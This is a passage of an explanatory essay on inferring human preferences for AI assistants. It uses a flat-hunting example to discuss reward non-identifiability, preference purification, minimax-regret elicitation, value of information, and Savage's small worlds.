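This doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that only one function fits. Their theorem assumes a preference between every pair of lotteries, including gambles between whole futures that nobody could offer Ana. If she had all those preferences, they would determine her utilities, and a function made of 1s and 0s would almost certainly be wrong. But then she would already have the ranking, as the attitude reading supposes. A theorist who has only her conduct as evidence must get the missing preferences from another source.

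Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a more everyday example. Someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. A reasonable explanation is that she gets more utility from an apple than from an orange. A degenerate one is that this exact sequence of purchases has a utility of 1. Both explanations fit her purchases perfectly, but only the first helps a shop assistant decide what to suggest when she comes back next week.

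They present this as a drawback of greater expressive power. A utility function over whole sequences can represent preferences, such as wanting to keep a promise, that a sum of step-by-step rewards often can't. But the wider the range of functions a modeller allows, the less any set of choices reveals about which one is right. Many of the extra functions are also too hard to maximise or even compute.

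### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, once people can make mistakes, going back to step-by-step rewards and choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not get rid of the degenerate explanations.

They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy specifying what she does in each state. The planner therefore contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows the entire policy, so the difficulty can't come from a lack of data.

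Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply ignore the reward function and output π. Ana's decision to take the tram flat therefore fits all of these explanations:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|
| A short journey above all | Well | The tram flat |
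| Quiet above all | Badly, because she viewed the tram flat at a quiet time of day | The canal flat |
| A long journey above all | By always taking the worst option | The canal flat |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Either flat |
| To do, at each moment, whatever she in fact does | Perfectly | Whatever she does anyway |

A friend might say either of the first two about her. The third takes a sensible explanation and reverses both the signs of the scores and the rule for choosing between them. If the tram flat scores 3 and the canal flat scores 1, someone who picks the highest score takes the tram flat. If the scores are −3 and −1, someone who picks the lowest score also takes the tram flat.

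Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits Ana's behaviour gives it at least half the worst possible regret.

Results like this often disappear when the observer favours simple hypotheses, but that preference doesn't rule out the competing explanations here. One hypothesis counts as simpler than another if a shorter computer program can describe its planner and reward function. A program for Ana's behaviour needs very little extra code to become the "wants nothing" explanation, so that explanation is close to the simplest possible. Reversing a sensible explanation takes little more than two minus signs, so an explanation and its reverse are about equally simple.

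The sensible explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify how large each of Ana's biases is, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what she will pay, and why the effect is bigger for some goods than for others. The claim that it is longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational and by the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, and no agreed definition of "reasonable" excludes such languages.

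Assistance games deal with this problem by making an assumption. Ana's request to view the canal flat first counted as evidence that she wanted quiet only because her assistant assumed that people who want quiet are more likely to make that request (80 per cent against 30). If the two figures had been swapped, the same request would have lowered the assistant's confidence that she wanted quiet from 50 to 27 per cent. The assistant can't learn from her choices which way round the figures go unless it already knows something about what she wants or how she chooses.

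### What designers can add

Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that the task is hopeless, since people regularly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. They inferred that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that machines will need such assumptions too.

A designer could restrict the form of the utility function, for example by assuming that Ana's satisfaction with a flat depends only on rent, travelling time and noise, with fixed weights. This excludes the 1-and-0 function and makes the model testable. Weights fitted to her first thirty viewings make predictions about the next twenty, whereas a function that gives 1 to whatever she did in the first thirty makes none. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that much of the practical value of reward and utility functions comes from engineers designing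 them to be compact. But a compact model still can't rule out the reversed explanation, because flipping the sign of every weight and assuming that Ana always picks the worst flat gives identical predictions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest resource rationality as a remedy, the hypothesis that much apparently irrational behaviour comes from using limited time and brainpower sensibly. Habits, for instance, save people the effort of planning, and Ana's 40-minute rule saved her reading time. The hypothesis makes the reversed explanation look very unlikely, since finding the worst flat takes as much thought as finding the best one and would do her no good. It also gives more weight to choices people make after longer thought, so three weeks of refusals might count for more than one excited message on a Sunday.

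They say only that this "may" avoid the problem. It is itself a normative assumption, as they recognise when they recommend it for trying to make sense of people as rational creatures. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, that biases might be the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. They thought it would be extremely hard to apply. It would also require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, and they are not. A designer who has the wrong model of Ana's mistakes will also misread her goals.

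What Ana says is another kind of evidence. She can tell her assistant, "I hate the noise, but I can't face that bus every morning." Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that decisions alone may reveal too little about the values behind them, and that language models seem to learn from human text how people use words like "helpful" and "honest". They suggest building this knowledge into a three-stage model of decisions. Ana would first judge each flat separately for quiet, convenience and so on, then weigh those judgements against each other as far as she could, and finally choose.

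But speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. Someone who always picks what she likes least might also say the opposite of what she means. Ana's remark about the bus is good evidence only if people usually mean what they say. That assumption is very reasonable, and a designer should make it, but Ana's behaviour alone doesn't establish it. What people say also depends on how they are asked, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

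Any of these additions makes the ranking more than a summary of Ana's choices. The assistant is estimating what Ana wants apart from her mistakes, so it needs some account of what counts as a mistake.

### The search for an error-free chooser

Economists have argued over this since psychologists showed how much choices depend on irrelevant circumstances. In one experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug first were willing to sell it for a median of $7.12, although both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with money.

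Many behavioural economists respond by trying to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of attention, information, reasoning or self-control. Hausman named this approach "preference purification". Infante and colleagues describe a version in which a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers conflict. An analyst fits the answers with a psychological model that includes distorted probabilities and an exaggerated fear of losses, then removes both distortions and uses the expected-utility function that remains. An assistant could treat Ana's viewings the same way.

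Infante and colleagues object that such methods treat a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how good the fruit is for him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and acting on that feeling violates no principle of sound reasoning. So even SuperReasoner might have no preference between cake and fruit for an economist to recover.

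Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replied by questioning three criticisms he found in their paper: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policies should help people to choose instead of satisfying such preferences. In his own example, Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thought we can conclude from this that Joe prefers fruit, without supposing that there is a perfect reasoner inside him.

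Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered that Joe's regret depends on where he is. In front of the mirror, he thinks about his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, if he had brought too little money for cake, he might regret having to eat fruit. He values health, but also small pleasures and some spontaneity. They argued that nobody had supplied the standard of correct reasoning an economist would need to count the view from the mirror as the true one.

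Hausman is persuasive where all the evidence points the same way. His critics accept that such cases exist, as when people overpay for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. If two websites list the tram flat and one charges a higher booking fee, Ana's assistant can safely treat paying the higher fee as a mistake. The choice between quiet and a short journey is more like the one between cake and fruit. Ana may care more about the journey when she has just got off a crowded bus and more about quiet when she is standing by the canal, and neither state of mind is obviously mistaken.

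In *The precision fallacy*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2026) offers a version of purification that doesn't need an inner agent. She suggests thinking of a person's purified preferences as the ones they would have if they were rational, given their current desires and commitments. This is close to the reflective reading. Thoma then argues that even if rationality requires a consistent ranking, it may not determine which one.

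One of her examples is also about renting a flat. The first flat is small, has a medium commute and is close to nature. The second is medium-sized, has a short commute and is far from nature. The third is large, has a long commute and is a medium distance from nature. Someone who compares them two at a time by counting advantages prefers the second to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third, so their preferences form a cycle.

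On this view, rationality requires her to break the circle. She can do so by reversing any one of the three comparisons, and each reversal puts a different flat at the top of the list. If her desires don't favour one reversal over the others, there is no fact about which flat she would choose if she were rational. An assistant that recommends one of them as her "true" preference has made the choice for her. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer that, because someone ought to have precise preferences, we can measure her interests precisely before she has formed those preferences.

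### Which reading the defence needs

The as-if reading can't support the defence on its own. It is good enough for predicting Ana's choices, but it allows functions that make every outcome equally good, and it rules out helping her avoid a mistake. The attitude reading is true of parts of the ranking, since Ana does dislike long journeys, but nobody has an attitude to each of 2¹⁰⁰ futures.

That leaves the reflective reading, which explains why an assistant should care about the ranking, since Ana herself would stand by these preferences. But reflection has to start from attitudes she actually has, or the assistant will be serving somebody else's preferences. And because she could reasonably reach several rankings in this way, "Ana's ranking" has to stand for all of them. A designer can still write down one of those rankings and treat it as if it were Ana's, but only where the others would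 give the same advice.

For the Sunday offer, some of the rankings Ana could reach put the canal flat first and others put the tram flat first, so the assistant should not pick one for her. But on nearly all of them, she would want to think about the fifty-minute journey before committing to a lease. The assistant should mention the journey, then send the offer if she still wants to.

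## How much of the ranking does an assistant need?

Ana's assistant could handle her Sunday offer without knowing which flat she would end up preferring, because nearly every ranking she might reach favoured mentioning the journey first. The second claim in the defence is that most decisions are like this. To choose well among its options, the assistant usually needs only a small part of Ana's ranking.

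Picking the best option takes less information than ranking them all. Suppose Ana has a list of ten flats and the assistant can only ask which of two she prefers. It can find her favourite with nine questions by comparing the best flat so far with the next one on the list. It needs all nine because it must rule out nine flats and each question rules out at most one. To sort all ten, the assistant must identify which of 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders is Ana's. Twenty-one answers can distinguish only 2²¹ orders, about 2.1 million, so sorting takes at least 22 questions in the worst case.

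This saving is far too small for whole futures. Finding the best of 2¹⁰⁰ futures by comparing pairs would take 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 questions, and sorting them all would take only about a hundred times as many. A useful argument has to let the assistant dismiss huge numbers of possibilities without asking about each one.

In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) argued that software that helps people choose complicated products can often work with a very partial description of what someone wants. In many cases, if not most, they thought this was enough to find the best option or one close to it. The software can ignore preferences about products that don't exist, and it doesn't need precise preferences among products that are certain to be worse than something else on offer. It can also stop before finding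 the best product, once further questions would take more effort than the improvement is worth.

The same argument works for futures. Two utility functions can differ on any number of futures and still make the same action best in every situation the assistant will face. If they do, the assistant doesn't need to know which one is Ana's.

### Four flats

Suppose Ana is choosing from four flats, and the assistant knows only a range for how much each is worth to her, on a scale from 0 to 100.

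| Flat | Possible values | Most Ana could lose by taking it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60–80 | 10 |
| B | 50–70 | 30 |
| C | 10–40 | 70 |
| D | 0–30 | 80 |

Four flats have 24 possible strict rankings, and these ranges rule out all but four. The order of A and B is still uncertain, as is the order of C and D, but even the lowest value for B is above the highest value for C. The assistant can therefore drop C and D without asking Ana anything. There may well be a fact about which of those two she would prefer, but it doesn't affect what the assistant should recommend.

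The last column gives each flat's maximum regret. If Ana takes A, she loses at most 10, which happens when A is worth 60 and B is worth 70. If she takes B, she loses at most 30, which happens when B is worth 50 and A is worth 80. Boutilier and colleagues define maximum regret in three stages. Let U be the set of utility functions the assistant considers possible, and let x and y be available options.

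- The pairwise regret of x against y is R(x, y) = max [u(y) − u(x)], taken over every u in U.
- The maximum regret of x is MR(x) = max R(x, y), taken over every available y.
- The minimax regret is MMR = min MR(x), taken over every available x.

When the ranges are independent, the pairwise regret of choosing one flat over another is the top of the other flat's range minus the bottom of the chosen flat's range. Choosing A gives the minimax regret, which is 10. If Ana's true values lie within the ranges, no other flat can be more than 10 points better for her than A.

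Minimax regret also avoids the bug in Hadfield-Menell's cautious robot. In Ana's version, one candidate scored the canal and tram flats 4 and 1, and the other scored them 2 and 3. Choosing the canal flat can lose at most 1 point and choosing the tram flat can lose 3, so minimax regret favours the canal flat. Adding 10 to both scores in one candidate doesn't change the differences between them, so the recommendation stays the same. But if the second candidate's scores are multiplied by 10, to 20 and 30, choosing the canal flat can lose 10 points and the rule switches to the tram flat. The candidates therefore need a common unit, which designers usually get by fixing the same best and worst outcomes for all of them.

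So the assistant needs fewer of Ana's preferences, but it needs to know more about how strong they are. If it had her complete order of the four flats, it could pick the first without knowing how strongly she preferred it. Boutilier and colleagues point out that with only part of the order, the assistant needs some measure of strength to judge how good a choice is when it may not be her favourite, and whether to keep asking questions.

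### What a question is worth

A regret of 10 is a worst case, and the assistant may think it very unlikely. If it can put probabilities on Ana's possible utilities, it can work out the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For a question q with possible answers a,

VOI(q) = Σ P(a) · max E[u(x) | a] − max E[u(x)]

where both maxima run over the available options x. The first term is the average value of whatever the assistant will choose once it has heard the answer, and the second is the best it can do now. If no answer would change its choice, the question is worth nothing. Asking Ana whether she prefers C to D would cut the possible rankings from four to two and still be worthless.

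Now suppose the values of A and B are independent, with every value in each range equally likely. A is worth 70 on average and B is worth 60, so the assistant would recommend A. If it learned both values first, it would switch whenever B turned out higher. That can happen only when both values fall between 60 and 70, which has a probability of ¼. B is higher in half of those cases, so the probability of a switch is ⅛. When B is higher, it leads by 3⅓ points on average. Learning both values is therefore worth ⅛ × 3⅓, or about 0.42 points. If the time and annoyance of answering the questions would outweigh 0.42 points for Ana, the assistant shouldn't ask them.

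Learning only one of the two values is worth nothing, because B's highest possible value, 70, is no better than A's average, and A's lowest possible value, 60, is no worse than B's average. An assistant that judged each question on its own would find neither worth asking and would miss the 0.42 points. But it could ask Ana which flat she prefers. If she can answer reliably, her answer is worth the full 0.42, because it identifies the better flat without either number.

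Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) show in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that, in general, the best set of options to recommend to someone is also the best set to ask her to choose from, if the system looks only one question ahead. Finding the most valuable question can still be hard. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues write that the value of information is an appealing guide but takes too much computing to use with a large catalogue. They developed an approximation that suits modern machine-learning software.

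A question can reduce the maximum regret even when its value of information is zero. Suppose the assistant asks whether A is worth at least 70. If Ana says yes, B can't be better, so she knows A is the best flat and the maximum regret falls from 10 to zero. But the assistant would have recommended A after either answer, so by the formula above the question's value of information is zero.

Boutilier and colleagues thought such proof was often worth having. They reported that some business clients who used automated systems of this kind wanted a guarantee that they weren't forgoing money, even if they were unlikely to be. They also argued that it is hard to find sensible probabilities for the utility functions of a wide range of users, and easier to find upper and lower bounds. Ana would probably settle for the odds on a one-year lease, but she might want the guarantee if she were buying the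 flat.

### Why one best guess is not enough

The averages for the four flats are 70, 60, 25 and 15, which gives the assistant a complete ranking of A, B, C, D. It could treat this as Ana's ranking.

But *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* notes that averaging is safe only if no further evidence can arrive. In the example of the four flats, the averages would be the same if the assistant knew for certain that A was worth 70 and B was worth 60. Asking Ana to choose between them would then be pointless, but with the original ranges it is worth 0.42 points. An assistant that keeps only the averages can't tell these two situations apart.

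So the assistant doesn't need Ana's full ranking, but it does need a best guess at it and an estimate of how wrong that guess could be wherever an error would change its recommendation. It has to account for the overlap between A and B, though it can leave out the uncertainty about C and D for now.

### Counting the questions

Boutilier and colleagues tested partial elicitation on two problems far larger than a choice among four flats. In one, a simulated customer was buying a house described by 20 features, such as its age and yard size, which allowed 47,775,744 combinations. The other was a car-rental problem with 26 features and nearly 62 billion combinations. There were too many combinations to score separately, so they assumed that a customer's utility was a sum of smaller functions, each of which depended on a few features. The house model then needed only 160 numbers, and could still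 represent, for instance, someone who would accept a small yard if the house was near a park.

The software started with a range for each number. It asked questions such as "Is this combination worth more than 50?" and used each answer to raise the bottom of the range or lower the top. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so designers can rephrase the question as a choice between the combination for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, like the gamble that gave the tram flat its score of 0.6.

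They compared several ways of choosing the next question. One always halved the widest remaining range. Another asked about the widest range that affected either the software's current recommendation or the rival option that could cause the most regret. The second method did much better because the first wasted questions on products nobody could buy.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) extended the method to decisions made over many steps, which brings it closer to assistance games. The software chose a policy instead of a single product. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy leads there, with later visits counting for less. If neither the current policy nor its strongest rival reaches a state, the rewards there don't affect the comparison, so the software doesn't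 need to ask about them.

They tried this on random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, and on a problem of sharing computing resources between two servers. The table gives results for the second method of choosing questions. Percentages are shares of the best achievable value.

| Problem | Unknown numbers | Questions | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| House purchase | 160 | About 120 | From 40% to under 5% |
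| Car rental | 150 or 435 | 80 | From 18% to under 2% |
| Car rental, continued | 150 or 435 | 160 | Almost zero |
| Random problems | 50 | Under 100 on average | Zero |
| Two servers | 900 | 200 | Almost zero |

Boutilier and colleagues say the car model has 435 unknown numbers in one part of their paper and 150 in another, so 160 questions could mean about one for each number or roughly one for every three.

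The random problems are the best evidence for the second claim. When the software had found a provably optimal policy, 67.8 per cent of its original uncertainty about the rewards remained, measured by the total width of the ranges. The method that always halved the widest range left only 15.6 per cent, but took longer to find good policies because less of what it learned helped it choose one. In the server problem, the better method asked about only 12 per cent of the 900 numbers. Regan and Boutilier also found that in the random problems the software usually reached a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, and used the rest to prove it.

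In the house problem, most of the saving came from assuming that utility was a sum of small functions. That assumption cut nearly 48 million numbers to 160 before the software asked anything. Careful questioning then reduced the 160 numbers to about 120 questions. The researchers supplied the form of the utility function themselves and listed learning it from users as an unsolved problem. If the form leaves out something Ana cares about, no question based on that form will reveal it.

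Boutilier and colleagues also proved a limit on how much good questions can help. With n unknown numbers, n questions that halve the widest ranges are enough to halve an upper bound on the regret, and in some problems no method is faster. This happens, for example, when a utility function adds up separate features, all the features are equally uncertain, and customers can have any combination. The software then has to learn about every feature, and no finite number of questions is sure to bring the regret to zero. The second claim therefore depends on the problem. It holds when the market or the laws of nature rule out most combinations, or when a few features dominate.

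All these customers were simulated by programs that drew a utility function at random within the starting ranges and answered every question correctly from it. Real people give inconsistent answers, and sometimes they have no answer. Boutilier and colleagues suggested treating "I don't know" as a sign that two options are nearly equal in value, but Ana might say it because she can't compare quiet with a short journey at all. Simulations also can't show whether people would accept advice based on minimax regret. Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) studied this in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, with 40 people using a system that helps students find rented accommodation.

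Work on AI assistance has also moved toward tying what an assistant learns to the decisions it has to make. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that gives advice while it is still learning what the person wants and how her choices go wrong, so it can reduce the uncertainty that affects its own decisions. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) contrasts ordinary reward learning, which tries to recover the person's objective from feedback, with an assistant that jointly plans what to learn and what to do.

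An assistant that waited to identify a person's goal exactly before helping would be useless. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies an assistance game in which the person could have any of about 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. Earlier studies used small grid worlds with around ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons. If all 10⁴⁰⁰ goals were equally likely, identifying the right one would take about 1,329 yes-or-no answers, even with perfectly chosen questions.

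### Which differences matter for which use

An assistant can use a reward function to choose a flat or to predict how Ana will behave, and a difference between two reward functions may matter for one use but not the other. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which differences matter for many such uses in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

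Since many reward functions can fit even unlimited data, they call the reward function only partially identifiable. Write R* for the true reward function, f(R) for the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) for whatever the designer wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. A learner can do no better than find some R′ with f(R′) = f(R*). This is good enough for the designer's purpose if

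f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*)

for every possible R* and R′. In words, all the reward functions that the data can't tell apart have to give the same result when the designer uses them.

The best-known harmless difference is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′. Suppose Φ is 10 when Ana has a viewing booked and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Booking a viewing then earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. Once the viewing is over, she loses 10 points, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel. The original and shaped reward functions differ on whether a booked viewing has value in itself, but the same policy is always optimal under both, so the assistant never has to find out which is right.

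Some kinds of data reveal more about Ana's preferences than others. Perfectly reliable comparisons between trajectories give only the order of her preferences, not their strength. When outcomes depend on chance, the assistant may need to know the strength too, as in the case of the office move. Skalse and colleagues found that noisy comparisons can be more informative. In a standard model of noise, people make more mistakes when two trajectories are close in value. If Ana picks one trajectory over a rival 73 per cent of the time, and picks another over the same rival 95 per cent of the time, the assistant can work out how much larger the second difference in value is. This relies on unlimited data and on Ana's mistakes following the model exactly.

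For most of the other data sources they studied, the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the designer only wants an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. This strongly supports the second claim. But they warn that, in practice, learning programs often fail to find the optimal policy. A designer may then want to preserve the order of all the policies, which requires more of the ranking than identifying the best one.

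### New options and new powers

The options Ana had determined what the assistant could ignore. Suppose someone else rents A and B before she signs. Her choice is now between C and D, so asking which of them she prefers, which was worthless before, becomes useful. If the values are again independent and uniform, this question is worth about 1.48 points, more than three times as much as the question about A and B.

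The assistant was still right not to ask earlier, provided it can ask now. If the letting agent wants a decision within the hour and Ana is on a plane, the assistant has to choose without her answer. An assistant that knows less in advance relies more on reaching the person when her options change.

A new option can also change the choice between old ones. Suppose flat F is worth between 40 and 90, and flat G between 50 and 70. The maximum regret is 30 for F and 40 for G, so the rule picks F. Then flat H comes on the market, worth between 0 and 95. The maximum regrets are now 55 for F, 45 for G and 90 for H, so the rule picks G, even though nothing about F or G has changed and Ana isn't going to take H. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that minimax regret breaks the usual principle that irrelevant options should make no difference. An assistant that compared the midpoints of the ranges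 would pick F both times.

Changing what the assistant can do causes a deeper problem. Suppose that when Ana moves into a flat, she has an even chance of quiet or noisy neighbours. Her true rewards are 10 for quiet neighbours and 2 for noisy ones, but the assistant has learned the reverse. Moving in has an average reward of 6 under both versions, so they recommend the same actions, and the assistant can't tell them apart by watching her choose between flats with these odds. The error is harmless as long as the odds stay even.

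Then Ana lets the assistant contact residents before it recommends a building, and it finds one where the chance of quiet neighbours is 90 per cent. Moving there is worth 9.2 to her on average, but the assistant scores it at only 2.8, so it will use what it learns from residents to steer her towards buildings with noisy neighbours.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Some reward functions match the true one perfectly in the environment where the assistant learned, yet assign arbitrary values to actions whose consequences have different probabilities in the new environment. The result holds for a broad class of data, including the behaviour of a perfectly rational person. It requires rewards to depend on what happens next, as Ana's depend on what her neighbours turn out to be like. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, this particular ambiguity disappears.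 Data from several environments can also reduce it. For example, the assistant could watch Ana choose between a building with even odds of being quiet and one she knows is quiet.

Whether an assistant knows enough of the ranking therefore depends on the actions it can take and the environment it acts in. For an assistant that recommends flats, the designer can list the actions and check whether it knows enough. If Ana also lets it pay deposits from her savings, it needs to know what else she wants the savings for. If she lets it accept job offers for her, its choices affect far more of her future. Russell proposed his definition with very capable machines in mind, and those machines need to know most of the ranking.

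A capable assistant can sometimes help without the missing knowledge. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a machine in an assistance game will generally avoid changing things whose value to the person it doesn't know. Even if it knows nothing about her preferences, it will take actions that give her more options. Ana's assistant could reserve both A and B for a week and let her decide. But reserving flats costs money, and the assistant can't tell whether a second reservation is worth the fee without knowing something about how else she would use the money.

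An assistant that filters the listings also helps determine which flats Ana can choose from. If it never shows her a flat with a garden, it never needs to learn how much she would like one, and its maximum regret over the flats it shows can be very low, so designers should measure regret against every flat she could have rented.

The bound of 10 for flat A also holds only if the ranges are right. If A is worth 45 to Ana and B is worth 70, she loses 25 points by taking A, even though the assistant calculated that she could lose at most 10. Getting the ranges right is hard even for four flats, because each range has to cover everything that could follow from living in that flat.

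## Can a short-term problem stand in for the whole future?

People work out what a flat is worth by solving a smaller problem, usually one about the near future, and hoping that it gives the same answer as going through each future the flat could lead to.

Leonard Savage, who coined the term "small worlds", described this habit in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". His son quotes the passage in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay about critics of his father's approach.

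Savage's theory is a very literal version of the advice to look before you leap. Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, explains that a person in this theory decides once, now, for every contingency. Suppose ten yes-or-no events happen to Ana in sequence during her first year, and she can respond to each in two ways. Her response can depend on everything that has happened so far, so her plan has to cover 2,046 situations. Before signing the lease, she would have to pick one of 2²⁰⁴⁶ such plans, a number larger than 1 followed by 615 zeros.

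Savage knew that nobody could do this. In a passage that Kim quotes, he called the idea "utterly ridiculous" if carried to extremes, and said that people couldn't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He proposed that people cross most bridges later and confine their attention to a world small enough that they can look before they leap. He called the full problem, which includes everything that could matter, the grand world. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the same proverbs to distinguish small worlds, where you can always look before you leap, from large ones, where there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them.

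### The condition Savage needed

A small world is useful only if it leads to the same choice as the grand world. Kim's example of how this can fail is Carl, who has always wanted to climb Everest and to snorkel in the Maldives. He has inherited enough money for the Maldives. A friend offers him an investment that would pay for Everest if it succeeds.

Suppose Carl values the Everest trip at 100, the Maldives at 50 and staying at home with no money at 0 (the numbers are invented). If the investment has a 60 per cent chance of working, it is worth 60 to him, so he invests. He then realises that the 100 assumed he would reach the summit, which depends on the weather, and that a trip without the summit is worth only 20. If the chance of good weather is 50 per cent, the Everest trip is worth 60 on average and the investment is worth 36, so he should go to the Maldives instead.

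Carl had treated "a trip to Everest" as a definite result, but it was a gamble whose odds he hadn't considered. Every outcome in a small world is a gamble of this kind, including "Ana lives in the canal flat".

Kim states the condition in terms of refinements, which are more detailed descriptions of the same decision. If f and g are two options in the simple model, and R(f) and R(g) are the same options in a refined one, then

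f is at least as good as g if and only if R(f) is at least as good as R(g)

for every pair of options and every refinement R. A stricter version also requires the person's probabilities and utilities to agree between the two models. An assistant that recommends one flat can manage with less than either version, because it only needs the best flat to stay the best.

Kim argues that no model a person can grasp will pass. However much detail Carl adds, he can ask another question whose answer is connected to something already in the model, or which reminds him of something he cares about. For example, he might ask about frostbite or whether he will need the money later. He could go on until he had included everything, but then he wouldn't understand the model. Kim compares complete descriptions of the world to sounds too high for anyone to hear. People have no opinion about which of two such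 sounds is more pleasant, so it makes no sense to demand that their opinions be consistent.

This argument rests on what Kim calls a simple intuition, that almost everything that could be relevant is relevant. The argument is more convincing about the values Carl assigns than about his choice, which depends more on the size of the gap between his options than on the number of details left out. Each new question may well change the value he puts on Everest, but if the alternative to investing were a weekend at home worth 5, he could make many such changes before investing stopped being the better option.

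Nobody can check the condition directly, since anyone who knew the grand-world answer wouldn't need the small world. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, concluded that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use in them. On his account, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to one faced by a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may or may not be convincing, and he thought other arguments are sometimes better.

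If Shafer is right, Ana may have no grand-world judgment for her assistant to match. The assistant can still estimate how large an error in the small problem would have to be to change its recommendation.

### One number for everything later

Suppose Ana is choosing between two more flats. Builders will work next to flat A for a year, after which it will be very pleasant. Flat B is comfortable now, but the landlord plans to raise the rent.

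| | First year | Everything later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Flat B | 26 | 34 | 60 |

An assistant that looks only at the first year picks B by 6 points. The full sum favours A by 10. The assistant can get the right answer without simulating Ana's whole life if it adds one figure to each first-year score, 50 for A and 34 for B. These figures are end-state values, numbers standing for everything that may follow the point at which the model stops. With r for the reward at each step, s for the state, a for the action and V for the end-state value, a plan that runs for T steps has the score

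r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

Chess programs have long worked like this. They can't follow every line to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and score the positions they reach.

The end-state values can be approximate. Suppose each could be wrong by up to e points. In the worst case, the assistant has overrated A by e and underrated B by e, so the true gap is 10 − 2e. Flat A is still better if e is less than 5. In general, the choice is right if each end-state value is off by less than half the gap between the totals.

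Errors that affect both flats equally cancel out. For example, the assistant can ignore the possibility that Ana falls ill in three years if the illness would take away 30 points wherever she lives. It only has to check that A's later advantage over B, which it estimates at 16 points, is more than the 6 points A loses in the first year. This is much easier than estimating what the rest of Ana's life will be worth in either flat.

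But the first year alone gives no reason to believe that the advantage is more than 6, so someone has to supply one. The state at the end of the year must also record whatever makes the two futures differ. If the model records only that Ana has a flat, A and B get the same end-state value and the assistant wrongly picks B.

### Learning from short clips

Engineers often teach machines what people want by showing someone two short clips of behaviour and asking which she prefers. They can't show her two endless futures, because nobody could take in that much. To learn from her answers, they have to make an assumption about how she scores a clip, commonly that she adds up the rewards inside it.

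In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue that people also consider what will happen next. In their example, someone wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows the robot taking one step to the left, and the other shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. The first clip has the higher total reward, −1 against −2, but most people would choose the second because it leaves the robot nearer the treasure. Someone might choose the first if they believed that a robot leaving the grid on the left would reappear on the right.

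They therefore add an end-state value to the clip's rewards, as in the sum above. This value is the person's estimate of how good the rest of the future will be, and it may be wrong.

Ana's two flats show why the extra term matters. If the assistant shows her a year in each flat and asks which she prefers, she picks A, which scores 70 to B's 60. A learner that assumes she is scoring only the year itself will wrongly infer that she prefers a year next to the builders, which she rates 6 points lower. A learner that includes an end-state value can separate the value of the year from the value of what follows, for example by showing her clips in which she moves to the same third flat at the end of the year. Her later prospects are then equal, and she picks B.

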